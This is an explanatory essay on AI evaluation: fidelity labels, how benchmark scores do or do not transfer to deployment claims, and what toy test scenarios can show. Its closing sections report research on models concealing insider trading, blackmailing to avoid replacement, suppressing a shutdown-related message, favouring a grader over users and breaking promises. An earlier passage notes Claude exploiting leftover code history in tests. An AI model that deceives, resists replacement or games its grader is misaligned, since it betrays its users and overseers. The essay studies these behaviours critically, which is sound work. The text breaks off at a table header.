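# Fidelity Labels for AI Evaluations and When a Test Result Supports a Wider Claim

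## What a fidelity label says about a test result

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system tasks and scores what it does with them. Developers use evaluations to compare versions of a model, buyers to choose products, and governments to judge risks. The result is usually a percentage, which people often quote without the conditions behind it. A fidelity label is a short, structured statement of those conditions, attached to the score. It covers what kind of environment produced the score, how far the model could have been exposed to the test material beforehand, and how the test is known to differ from the target setting, which is the real situation that a claim is about. Fidelity is how closely the test environment matches the target setting in the respects that matter for the claim.

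### The parts of an evaluation

In a test of coding ability, the model is the trained network that produces text. The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records what it does. A model that uses tools over many steps in this way is called an agent. A grader, which may be a set of automatic tests, a person or another model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. The score is usually the success rate. The environment is everything around the model during the test, including the tasks, data, tools, permissions, real or simulated users, and the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may write in the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

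Changing any of these parts can change the score even if the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. Its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that nobody could reproduce exactly. With these bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Errors can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left over from earlier attempts. Developers have more reason to look for faults behind a low score than behind a high one, so errors that raise scores probably take longer to find.

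Even with a faultless grader, the same scores can support different conclusions depending on the harness in which each model ran. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in a shared harness, the four-point gap is evidence about the models under that harness. If each team tuned its own harness, the gap is between two complete systems, and nobody can tell how much of it is due to the model. Zhu and colleagues liken the shared harness to a wind tunnel, where engineers can compare two wing sections fairly, but only under the tunnel's conditions.

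A test result also depends on how success is counted. An agent that succeeds on 75% of single attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), if the attempts are independent. A customer who needs the agent to work every time should look at the lower number.

### Four classes of environment

A *toy fixture* is a small environment built to isolate one behaviour, not to reproduce a real setting in full. In one such task, given as an illustration in Anthropic's guide, the agent has to repair a login function that lets users in when the password field is empty. Two tests check that the program rejects empty and missing passwords, and another check confirms that the security log shows a blocked attempt. A pass is good evidence that the agent fixed this bug, but very little evidence that it can fix a different one.

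A *proxy benchmark* is a standard task set whose score stands in for something harder to measure. SWE-bench Verified is the best-known case in coding. It gives agents real problem reports from popular Python projects on GitHub and counts a solution as correct if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Scores had risen from 40% to above 80% in one year by the time Anthropic wrote its guide. Most people want to know how good the model is at software work, not whether it can fix those particular Python bugs. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, objects that people now treat benchmark performance as a proxy for real-world usefulness "often without sufficient evidence that this proxy relationship holds".

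A *private held-out set* consists of test items kept from model developers and the public, whether or not the items are realistic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started such a programme in July 2026. It runs volunteers' models on blind data in a sealed-off environment, and ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) lists the first tasks as image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Outside experts can contribute datasets, and NIST promises that nobody will train a model on the evaluation data, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The secrecy is meant to prevent contamination, which is a gain in score from information about the answers that the model got other than by using the claimed ability.

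The *production route* is the model, tools, settings, safeguards and traffic through which a product serves its real users. The payments company Stripe reports that it merges more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests (proposed code changes) every week after human review (cited in Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*). These are real changes to the company's code, but the count doesn't give a success rate without the number of pull requests that reviewers rejected.

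### Resemblance and exposure

The four classes differ along two dimensions, so they don't form a single ranking. Toy fixtures, proxy benchmarks and production routes differ in how much they resemble the target setting. A private held-out set differs from them in exposure, which is how far the test items, their sources or their answers could have reached the model. Every environment can be rated on both resemblance and exposure.

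| Resemblance | Open to anyone | Kept private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toy fixture | The login task in Anthropic's guide | A similar task that a company writes and never releases |
| Proxy benchmark | SWE-bench Verified | A hidden set of problem reports from closed projects |
| Production route | An agent's pull requests to an open-source project | An agent's pull requests to a company's internal code |

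A label that reads only "private held-out set" needs a second entry for how closely the test resembles real work. Keeping the login task private, for example, would not make it any more like a day's work in a software team. SWE-bench Verified has the opposite weakness. Its problems come from real projects, but those projects are open, so anyone assembling training data could have collected the problems together with their fixes.

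Evaluators often give up some realism to make results more comparable, or the reverse. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard profile for each AI agent that a financial firm uses, with two options for testing. The firm can test the agent in its own environment, which is close to real use but makes results hard to compare between firms. Or an independent assessor can run the agent in a shared reference environment, on hidden scenarios that change over time. Those results are comparable, and a developer would struggle to prepare for the specific questions, but the reference environment is not any firm's production system, which creates what Hsu and colleagues call "transfer uncertainty".

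A test's resemblance to real use can also affect how a model behaves. Models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then act differently than they would with users. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes one remedy, in which evaluators take the opening of a real conversation, remove identifying details and let a new model continue it. Models show evaluation awareness in these tests at rates close to those in production traffic.

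A realistic environment can still have faults. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) defines fidelity as whether an artificial environment faithfully reflects the systems, physical dynamics or user behaviour that it models, and distinguishes this from correctness. CORE-Bench's trouble with decimal places was a correctness problem, so more realism would not have fixed it.

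An environment's fidelity also depends on what the test is meant to show. "Fidelity is always fidelity to a claim", write Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) in *AI Sandboxes*, a paper mostly about robots and other physical systems. Their example is a simulator that looks right but gets the physics of contact wrong. Coding tests are similar. SWE-bench Verified contains real bugs from real projects, so it resembles a programmer's work fairly well for testing whether an agent can find and fix a bug. But no maintainer reads the patch, so the resemblance is poor if the question is whether the project would accept it.

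A production result is not always better evidence than a toy one. Monitoring a live product shows what real users do, but as Anthropic points out, there is often no known right answer to grade against. If someone wants to know whether an agent can repair an empty-password bug, a toy fixture will give a faster and clearer answer than a month of traffic.

### Where the label comes from

The four-class label combines pieces of published practice but is not an adopted standard. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that any standards body has adopted a similar label.

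The closest published equivalent to a fidelity label is a rule in the draft by Hsu and colleagues. It requires each test result to come with a statement of how closely the test matched the real deployment in its tools, data, policies, access permissions, response times, failure conditions and population covered, and of any known differences. This statement includes most of what a fidelity label needs, but the rule exists only in a working draft for one industry.

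In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) grade how closely test environments resemble live systems, using five levels: recorded logs, tools whose responses a language model makes up, isolated sandboxes, containers with real tools, and live systems. Of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they sorted, 34 use sandboxes, four use containers, one uses made-up tool responses and one is live. They found that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that test similar risks. This comparison uses published results from benchmarks whose tasks and scoring also differ, so realism may not account for the whole gap. None of the six axes in their scheme covers exposure.

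*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of how command-line agents cope with changed surroundings, uses two ratings for realism. A language model rates each change from 1 to 5 on whether it could arise in practice, and again on how faithfully the test reproduces it. The median ratings were 4 and 5, respectively. Separating the two is useful because a test can faithfully reproduce an unlikely event. Both ratings are a language model's judgments, however, not a comparison with an actual deployment.

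Official documents are at an earlier stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a voluntary draft in January 2026, said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". On 24 November, NIST was seeking comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to test under conditions as close to real use as is practical, but its guidance does not cover how to interpret the results. An international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, was still a proposal in April, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026).

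### Three claims of growing width

Stanford HAI's brief boils the checking of any claim about AI down to three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? A label helps with the second question. For the first, it is useful to have a fixed set of claims that one coding score might tempt someone to make:

1. The agent passes these coding tests.
2. It writes code that maintainers would accept.
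3. It can be deployed unattended.

The claim that an AI system passes the tests applies only to the test environment. If the grader is sound and the system has made enough attempts, the score directly supports that claim, and a fidelity label adds only the conditions under which the result holds.

The claim about maintainers is a transfer claim, a statement that a result from one environment also holds in a target setting. Here the target setting is a project whose maintainers read each patch and may refuse it because it is clumsy, ignores the project's conventions or solves a problem they did not want solved. A test suite checks for none of these problems, so the claim needs transfer evidence, which is data or argument that links results in the test environment to results in the target setting. The most direct kind is paired evidence, which comes from measuring the same systems in both places.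 In this case, that would mean giving maintainers the same patches that passed the tests.

In measurement theory, construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and external validity is whether a finding holds outside the conditions in which it was made. If agents can pass a bug-repair test by recalling published fixes, their scores lack construct validity as a measure of repair skill. If they work out the fixes themselves in small, tidy projects but fail in large, untidy ones, the scores measure a real skill but lack external validity.

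The claim about unattended deployment is wider still, and testing it requires a definition of "unattended". Hsu and colleagues provide a usable one in their five tiers of autonomy. At the lowest tier, the agent can only read or suggest. Higher up, a person approves every material action. Above that, the agent handles whole tasks but asks for help when it is unsure. At the top tier, it acts within set limits without real-time approval, software blocks anything outside those limits, and a person learns afterwards what the agent did. Evidence for that tier has to cover things a coding score doesn't measure, such as what the agent does when a tool fails, whether the limits hold, and whether it can stop safely with nobody watching.

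Stripe's 1,300 weekly pull requests illustrate the difference between the two wider claims. They come from the production route and are direct evidence that reviewers at one company accept a good deal of agent-written code. But a person reviewed every one before it was merged, so the figure doesn't show how many would have caused trouble without review.

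## When a result in one environment supports a claim about another

A coding agent's benchmark score supports a claim about maintainers or unattended work only if something links the test to the claim. That link may be evidence or only an assumption.

### What links a test to a claim

Stanford HAI's three questions (what is the claim, what did the test cover, do the two match?) condense a longer paper by the same group, *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). The paper builds on a remark by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score can therefore support one conclusion but not another. An AI system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the techniques overlap. Its success gives much weaker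 support to the claim that it reasons like a human expert, because human reasoning also takes common sense and the ability to adapt, and Olympiad problems test little of either.

The amount of evidence needed to link a result to a claim depends on what the claim is about. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a criterion, which people can measure directly, from a construct, an abstract quality such as "reasoning" that people can only infer.

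The easiest case is a claim about what the test measured. If an agent repairs 80% of the bugs in a benchmark, someone may claim that it will repair about 80% of similar bugs. This claim needs content validity, meaning the test covers the relevant cases. It also needs external validity if it has to hold in a different context.

A claim about maintainers concerns a different criterion from the one measured, so it depends mostly on criterion validity. A test has criterion validity if its score predicts the other measurement or agrees with an established standard for it. This doesn't require agreement on what "coding ability" is. Similarly, if Olympiad accuracy reliably predicts linear algebra accuracy, people can use it as a predictor even if theorists disagree about what it measures.

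"This model is a good software engineer" is a claim about a construct, and construct validity is harder to establish. The parts of the test should reflect the parts of the ability, and scores should agree with other measures of the same ability rather than merely reflect something else, such as memory. Checking this requires an account of how abilities relate to one another and to what people can observe, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. Psychologists have developed such networks for human intelligence, but according to Salaudeen and colleagues, AI still lacks one.

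Their main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with PhDs score about 65%. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence about graduate-level science in general, since GPQA covers only three subjects and has no open-ended questions. It is poor evidence of general reasoning, because nobody has shown that the questions measure reasoning rather than knowledge or memory. Even evaluation experts can disagree about how well a result supports the narrowest of these claims. The paper calls GPQA's generalization to other tests unverified, while Stanford HAI's brief, by four of the same authors, treats it as demonstrated.

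Even a plain average assumes a theory of ability. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) points out that averaging treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, a statistical method behind many adaptive exams, accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong from weak test-takers, so two models with the same accuracy can have different estimated abilities. Both methods treat mistakes as random noise. But language models often make systematic mistakes when the wording of a question changes, and benchmarks usually word each question in only one way.

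Even if someone overcame these difficulties and showed that a model is skilled at repairing bugs, that wouldn't establish that it will repair them successfully in practice. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes this argument about capabilities in general. For example, a skilled agent can fail at a company whose tickets (written requests for changes) leave out much of the information it needs. A claim about the agent's performance at that company needs its own support, which is easier to check if someone writes down its assumptions.

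### A form of words for a bounded claim

Singh and colleagues propose a standard sentence for this purpose. It has slots for the test environment (which they call a sandbox), the assumptions, the ways in which testers could intervene, the method of measurement, the system, the property it showed, the set of scenarios and the uncertainty. It ends by saying that the result supports a particular deployment claim but does not prove it. For a hypothetical coding agent, the sentence might read:

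> In a sealed copy of twelve open-source projects, which was reset before each attempt, the agent's fixes passed the projects' own tests for 80% of 200 reported bugs (±5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence). Assuming that a passing test means a correct fix and that these projects resemble the company's, this result supports, but does not prove, the claim that the agent can repair bugs in the company's projects.

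That claim is modest, but it makes one common mistake harder to make. Singh and colleagues think that unstated assumptions mislead readers more than wrong ones do, because readers assume the most favourable version. They list six kinds of assumption. The last column shows how each applies to the coding agent.

| Assumption | What it concerns | For the coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity | Which features of the real setting the environment reproduces | The build tools behave as they do at the company |
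| Coverage | Which situations, faults and attacks the test includes | The 200 bugs include the rare, expensive kinds |
| Observability | What testers can measure and what stays hidden | The logs would show if the agent had altered the tests |
| Containment | Which harms the environment prevents if something goes wrong | The agent cannot reach live servers or passwords |
| Transfer | Why the results should hold elsewhere | Agents that do better here also do better at the company |
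| Governance | Who can audit the test, and how its results enter a decision | An outside reviewer can rerun the attempts |

Of these assumptions, fidelity and coverage are reasons to believe that a result will transfer. Observability and governance determine whether anyone can check the claim, so a weakness in either leaves the claim unproven but no less likely to be true. For example, an agent with poor logs may still do good work at the company. Containment protects people during the test, but it can also limit what the test shows. If the agent had no access to passwords, the test can't show what it would do with them.

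The paper also describes six stages of testing: a fixed offline benchmark, a simulation that responds to the system's actions, a test with the production software, a test with the real hardware, a supervised field trial, and monitoring after release. Each stage drops a simplifying assumption and brings a new risk. Later stages usually provide stronger evidence, but Singh and colleagues say the order is not a ranking of quality. In a field trial, for example, human supervisors may mask a system's failures by correcting them, in which case the success rate reflects the system and its supervisors together.

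### The weakest-link rule

Most deployment claims rest on several assumptions at once, and Singh and colleagues offer a rule for combining the evidence. They grade an environment on fifteen dimensions, including fidelity, observability, containment, timing and the evidence that simulated results match real ones. The grades are Strong, Moderate, Weak and Absent, and a fifth grade, Unclear, counts as Absent. For a deployment claim D, the analyst selects the relevant dimensions, Rel(D). These are the ones whose failure would be enough, on its own, to invalidate the claim. If e(d) is the grade on dimension d, the evidence supports the claim at grade

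E(D) = min e(d), over every d in Rel(D).

The support for a claim is only as good as the lowest relevant grade. A single Absent outweighs any number of Strongs, and improving a dimension other than the weakest does not increase the support.

One of the paper's three worked cases concerns agents that use tools. The evidence comes from WebArena, a set of working, self-hosted websites, and ToolSandbox, which gives agents mock tools that keep track of earlier actions. The claim is that an agent with high scores on both can safely act on a user's real accounts. The evidence gets Strong for reproducibility and for observability, since the logs show every tool call. It gets Weak for containment because the tests don't model the authority that comes with a real account, Weak for attacks because the tasks rarely include malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads, and Weak for transfer because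 mock tools have no irreversible effects. It gets Absent for real-account consequences, so the claim as a whole gets Absent. The scores still support the narrower claim that the agent can complete these tasks with sandboxed tools.

That conclusion seems right, but the grade depends on how the analyst divides up the problem. Real-account consequence is not one of the fifteen dimensions. Singh and colleagues added it for this case, and without it the minimum would have been Weak. Their water-treatment testbed case also relies on an unlisted dimension, attack coverage, but the verdict there would be Weak either way. Adding a dimension can lower a minimum but never raise it, so an analyst who splits a problem into twenty parts will tend to reach a harsher verdict than one who splits it into five.

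The paper takes the relevant dimensions from safety standards where they exist, as they do for road vehicles and industrial control. No such standard covers agents that use tools, so for those the paper relies on its own threat analysis, and it concedes that this makes the verdict easier to contest. It also reports that specialists in simulation credibility considered this kind of rule and decided against it, preferring to keep the separate scores.

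The rule can be too lenient, although Singh and colleagues call it conservative. Suppose a claim needs three independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all three hold is 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), well below the minimum of 80%. Grades are not probabilities, as Singh and colleagues say, but weaknesses can add up in the same way, so three Moderate links may make a chain worse than Moderate. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes automated evaluation this way, using a three-layer model in which validity problems compound from one stage to the next.

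In other cases the rule is too strict. For example, an environment might reproduce a company's tools badly, so its fidelity is Weak, but the company might have found that ten agents had similar success rates there and on its real tickets. This paired evidence makes the poor fidelity much less important for predicting how an eleventh agent of the same kind will do. The analyst could drop fidelity from the relevant dimensions, but then that judgment, made before taking the minimum, would decide the result.

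The rule works best when a claim has several conditions and none can make up for another. For example, if nobody has checked whether an agent stays within its permissions, the claim that it is ready for unattended deployment is unsupported, however many bugs it has repaired. The rule works poorly for claims about averages. A rating of "Weak" is of little use to a company that wants to know what share of its tickets an agent will complete. If the company knows how its tickets differ from the test, it can often calculate the effect of the difference.

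### Reweighting a score for a different mix of tasks

The simplest calculation corrects for a different mix of tasks. The analyst sorts the tasks into types, takes the success rate for each type from the test, and averages these rates in the proportions of the target setting:

P*(success) = Σ P(success | task type) × P*(task type)

Here P is a probability in the test, the asterisk marks the target setting, and the sum runs over all task types.

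A hypothetical agent succeeds on 90% of well-specified tasks and 40% of vague ones. In a test where 90% of the tasks are well specified, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 85%. At a company where only 30% are well specified, the same agent should succeed on 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%. The rate is lower only because more of the company's tasks are vague, since the agent's success rate on each type of task is the same in both places.

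This requires the success rate for each type, but many benchmarks report only an average. MMLU, for example, averages accuracy over many academic subjects. With separate scores for each subject, a hospital and a law firm could each calculate an average that reflects their own questions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmarks publish scores weighted for a few typical deployments alongside the average.

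Reweighting can make a score much less precise. If the hypothetical test had 100 tasks, only ten were vague, so the 40% score on vague tasks rests on four successes. The standard error of the overall score is about 3 percentage points with the test's own mix, but about 11 with the company's mix, because 70% of the weight falls on those ten tasks. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) gives estimators for deployment-weighted scores. Its variance formula squares the weights, so heavily weighted tasks add a lot of noise.

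The method also requires every type of task in the target setting to appear in the test. Suppose a fifth of the company's tasks are of a type missing from the test, and the rest keep the 30/70 split. The overall success rate could then be anywhere from 44% to 64%, depending on how the agent does on that type.

### When success rates carry over

The formula holds only if the success rate within each type is the same in both settings. Suppose the company's vague tickets are vaguer than the benchmark's, and the agent completes only 20% of them. Its overall success rate would be 41% instead of the predicted 55%, and running more benchmark tasks would not reveal the error.

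Demographers were using the formula a century ago under the name standardization. In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) asked when it is valid. In their first example, researchers run a trial of a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, the researchers can weight the Los Angeles result for each age by that age's share of New York's population, without running a second trial.

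In the next example, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Language skills don't affect the outcome of the treatment, but they are correlated with age, which does affect it. The two cities have different levels of skill. This may be because their people differ in age, in which case the effect of the treatment may differ too. Or the ages may be the same and New Yorkers may pick up language skills earlier. Then the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment, and reweighting it would introduce an error. The data fit both explanations, so the researchers can choose the right formula only if they know why the cities differ.

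Ticket length could mislead an evaluator in a similar way. Long task descriptions in a benchmark may be clear because their writers filled in every detail, while tickets at a company may grow long because people keep arguing about what they want. An evaluator who sorted tasks by length would treat the company's most confused tickets like the benchmark's most careful ones and predict too high a success rate.

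To make such knowledge explicit, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each place where the two settings might differ. Reweighting by a variable is valid if, among people with the same treatment and the same value of that variable, the marked differences have no further influence on the outcome. This condition is called S-admissibility. For the coding agent, it would mean that among well-specified tasks, and likewise among poorly specified ones, no other difference between the benchmark and the company affects the agent's chance of success. This is a strong assumption, since the size of the codebase or the quality of its tests could easily matter. Dividing tasks into finer types makes the condition more plausible but leaves fewer test tasks of each type. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives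 a procedure for deciding from any such diagram whether a result can carry over at all.

In a third example from Pearl and Bareinboim, the treatment changes the variable used for the weights, so the weights must describe the target population under treatment. Coding agents may have the same effect if developers start giving them harder tickets once they can clear the easy ones. Last year's mix of tickets would then give the wrong weights.

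Pearl and Bareinboim also complain that papers on external validity list "threats", or things that might go wrong, but seldom state the assumptions under which a result would carry over. Listing threats looks prudent, while stating assumptions invites criticism. "Researchers prefer therefore to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private," they write. A fidelity label that listed only the known differences from the target setting would also leave out these assumptions.

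In real deployments the condition often fails. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of pneumonia detection, where models performed differently across hospitals and there was evidence that they could exploit hospital-specific information. The paper also warns that users' future requests may not follow the probability distribution specified for them.

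The most direct check is to test a small sample from the target setting. The company could give the agent fifty of its own vague tickets and compare the result with the benchmark's 40%. If the benchmark figure is based on enough tasks, this comparison would very probably detect a drop to 20%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses Pearl and Bareinboim's diagrams as the basis for a more formal check. It calibrates an automated judge's inexpensive scores against a more trusted measure of the outcome, then tests whether the calibration still holds for a different system or environment. Robotics researchers can make the same kind of comparison by running one control program in a simulator and on the robot.

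### Whether benchmarks take transfer for granted

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that inferring a capability from a benchmark score requires a "transferability assumption", which benchmarks usually make without showing that it holds. The problem gets worse as developers optimize for the benchmark, because success on it gradually becomes what the field means by the capability. The goal then changes along with the metric, which makes the problem harder to notice than ordinary metric gaming, where the original goal stays the same and people can see that the metric no longer tracks it.

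The paper proposes a four-step audit. The auditor states the capability claim, works out what theory of the capability it implies, derives what a system would need in order to have the capability, and asks whether the benchmark can distinguish such a system from one that reaches the same score in some other way. Kalaitzidis applies the audit to a proposal for AI systems that learn autonomously. Some of the learning theories the proposal draws on require a learner to correct itself through continuous feedback from its surroundings. The proposed evaluation uses fixed tasks and performance metrics, so in Kalaitzidis's view it could not show whether a system learned in this way or only produced similar results.

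Zhu and colleagues respond to a related objection, that sandboxed tests give up too much realism, by arguing that controlled and live tests are suited to different questions. Comparing two models requires matched conditions, as in their wind-tunnel analogy, and these are hard to provide on the live web. On BrowseComp, in which agents search the live web, an agent may get a question wrong because the search results have changed. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents, which makes the comparison fairer but does not show how an agent copes when the web changes. To test that, evaluators can run the same agent under several conditions chosen in advance and report the range of scores. After a controlled test, they should say only that one model outperformed another under the stated configuration.

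A benchmark result worded like that assumes no transfer, so Kalaitzidis's charge doesn't apply to it. But a buyer still can't tell from it which agent will do better at a particular company. Zhu and colleagues accept limits of this kind. They leave construct validity and contamination as separate problems and say that no finite set of test conditions can establish robustness in every deployment.

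The argument in *The Evaluation Trap* is strongest for constructs. The claim that a system "learns autonomously" is about how the system works, so a score that two different mechanisms could produce does not settle it. But test scores can support the claim that maintainers would accept an agent's patches if they reliably predict acceptance, however the agent produces the patches. The mechanism matters again when conditions change, because an agent that relied on a shortcut will tend to fail wherever the shortcut stops working. Kalaitzidis supports the argument with an audit of one proposal, not an experiment, but says it would be refuted if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as benchmarks designed through the audit. To test this, researchers would have to measure the same systems on both kinds of benchmark and then in the new conditions.

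## What toy fixtures can and cannot show

Toy fixtures aren't expected to resemble real use, so they are best suited to claims that don't depend on resemblance. Researchers use them to show that a behaviour can occur, to find its cause and to compare versions of a model. They can't use a toy fixture to estimate how often the behaviour will happen in practice, however many times they run it. The results are usually percentages, which readers easily mistake for such estimates.

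### Existence proofs

In an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, a language model managed a stock portfolio. Its manager wrote that the company needed a better quarter, and another employee passed on an insider tip. When the model later reported to the manager, it sometimes concealed that it had used the tip, after writing in its reasoning that it couldn't admit it. The experimenters call their result an existence proof and, as Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp*, "do not aim to draw conclusions about the likelihood" of such behaviour in practice.

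An existence proof only has to refute the claim that something never happens. If a developer says its model never deceives the people it works for, one well-documented counterexample is enough, however unusual the situation.

In a widely cited scenario from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model works as an assistant at a fictional company, faces replacement, and learns from an email that an employee who may block its goal is having an affair. The model blackmailed the employee. According to Summerfield and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers admit in their supplementary materials that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal, put the model under strong pressure and encouraged blackmail in other ways. The result shows that the model's safety training doesn't prevent blackmail in every situation, but not how often an assistant in a real office would blackmail anyone.

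### Why the percentages are not rates of real use

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built 11 environments to study unsanctioned behaviour, in which a model acts on its own in ways that people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. The first versions of the environments typically produced none of this behaviour, so the researchers altered them until some appeared. They think this practice is common in the field, and note that Anthropic's researchers list similar adjustments.

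A percentage obtained in this way partly reflects the search. Suppose researchers try twenty versions of a scenario, nineteen produce nothing, and the last produces blackmail in 60% of runs. The headline figure will be 60%, but the average over all versions is 3%. Neither figure is a rate for real use, and the reweighting formula can't turn either into one, because the fixture gives the rate for one strange type of situation and nobody has measured how often that situation arises in real offices. If it came up once in a million tasks, it would add less than one case of blackmail per million.

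The search can also mislead researchers about the cause of misbehaviour, a problem that Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. Suppose researchers include a shutdown threat in a scenario and adjust the other details until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer. Almost any change would probably have lowered the rate, because they tuned every other detail with the threat in place, so the drop doesn't show that the model was protecting itself. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions.

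### Are contrived scenarios over-read?

Summerfield and colleagues, who are also at AISI, compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for a chimpanzee called Nim, but after hours of studying video recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues suspect that people who write AI scenarios sometimes do much the same.

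A toy fixture can serve as a control. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a set of problems and also to shut down, and its wavering between the two looks like resistance to shutdown. For comparison, they could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavers just as much, conflicting instructions are enough to explain the result, without any resistance to shutdown.

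Summerfield and colleagues argue that even people worried about the worst case need to know more than what is possible. They say a single episode may be random variation. They also think a model that does harm only when instructed is a smaller risk than one with a tendency to do harm, because people can tell an obedient model what to do.

Contrived scenarios can matter in practice because an attacker can set one up on purpose, and a product with millions of users will meet some very odd situations by accident. Järviniemi and colleagues accept deliberate elicitation when the aim is only to demonstrate that safeguards can fail. That is a narrower claim than the one people usually repeat. A test can show that the model wrote a blackmail email in a particular scenario, even if the scenario is unrealistic. But the claim that the model blackmails people to avoid replacement is about cause, so it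 needs a comparison with runs in which nobody threatens to replace the model.

An existence proof also depends on an accurate account of what happened. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model, and that the full transcript isn't public.

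### Finding a cause

Toy fixtures are well suited to controlled comparisons because researchers can change one detail and keep the rest the same. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 factors independently in their environments and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. These included whether the model was threatened and whether the forbidden action would work. The other six included the date in the scenario and the amount of irrelevant text.

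The two groups of factors predicted unsanctioned behaviour about equally well. Giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with what people wanted, and explicitly instructing the model against misaligned behaviour had some of the largest effects. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, though models varied a lot. These findings count against interpreting every bad result as strategic self-protection.

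The researchers report effects as odds ratios. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. Even a precisely measured effect therefore can't tell us the rate in real use without a baseline from real use, and the effect might be different in that setting.

### From toy models to a production training run

Another experiment began with toy models and ended with a production training run. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether this teaches a model to pursue the grader's approval rather than what users or developers want. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these aims, because both usually lead to the same behaviour.

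The researchers made the aims conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and similar documents, which described a grader that rewards one style of Python code and users who prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. If R is the share of programs in the first style, the measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(grader wants this style, users want the other) − R(users want this style, grader wants the other).

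A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Early attempts that described only one party's preference failed because models inferred that the other parties shared it. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences directly in the prompt, since a capable model might recognize the test.

The researchers first checked the method on three toy models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training of that model. They then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. For one, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared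 with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2.

Finally, they applied the method to four saved copies from the training run of OpenAI's o3, none of which had received safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while gaps between other parties changed much less. For the earliest and latest copies, they also ran a version that tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

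| Copy of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
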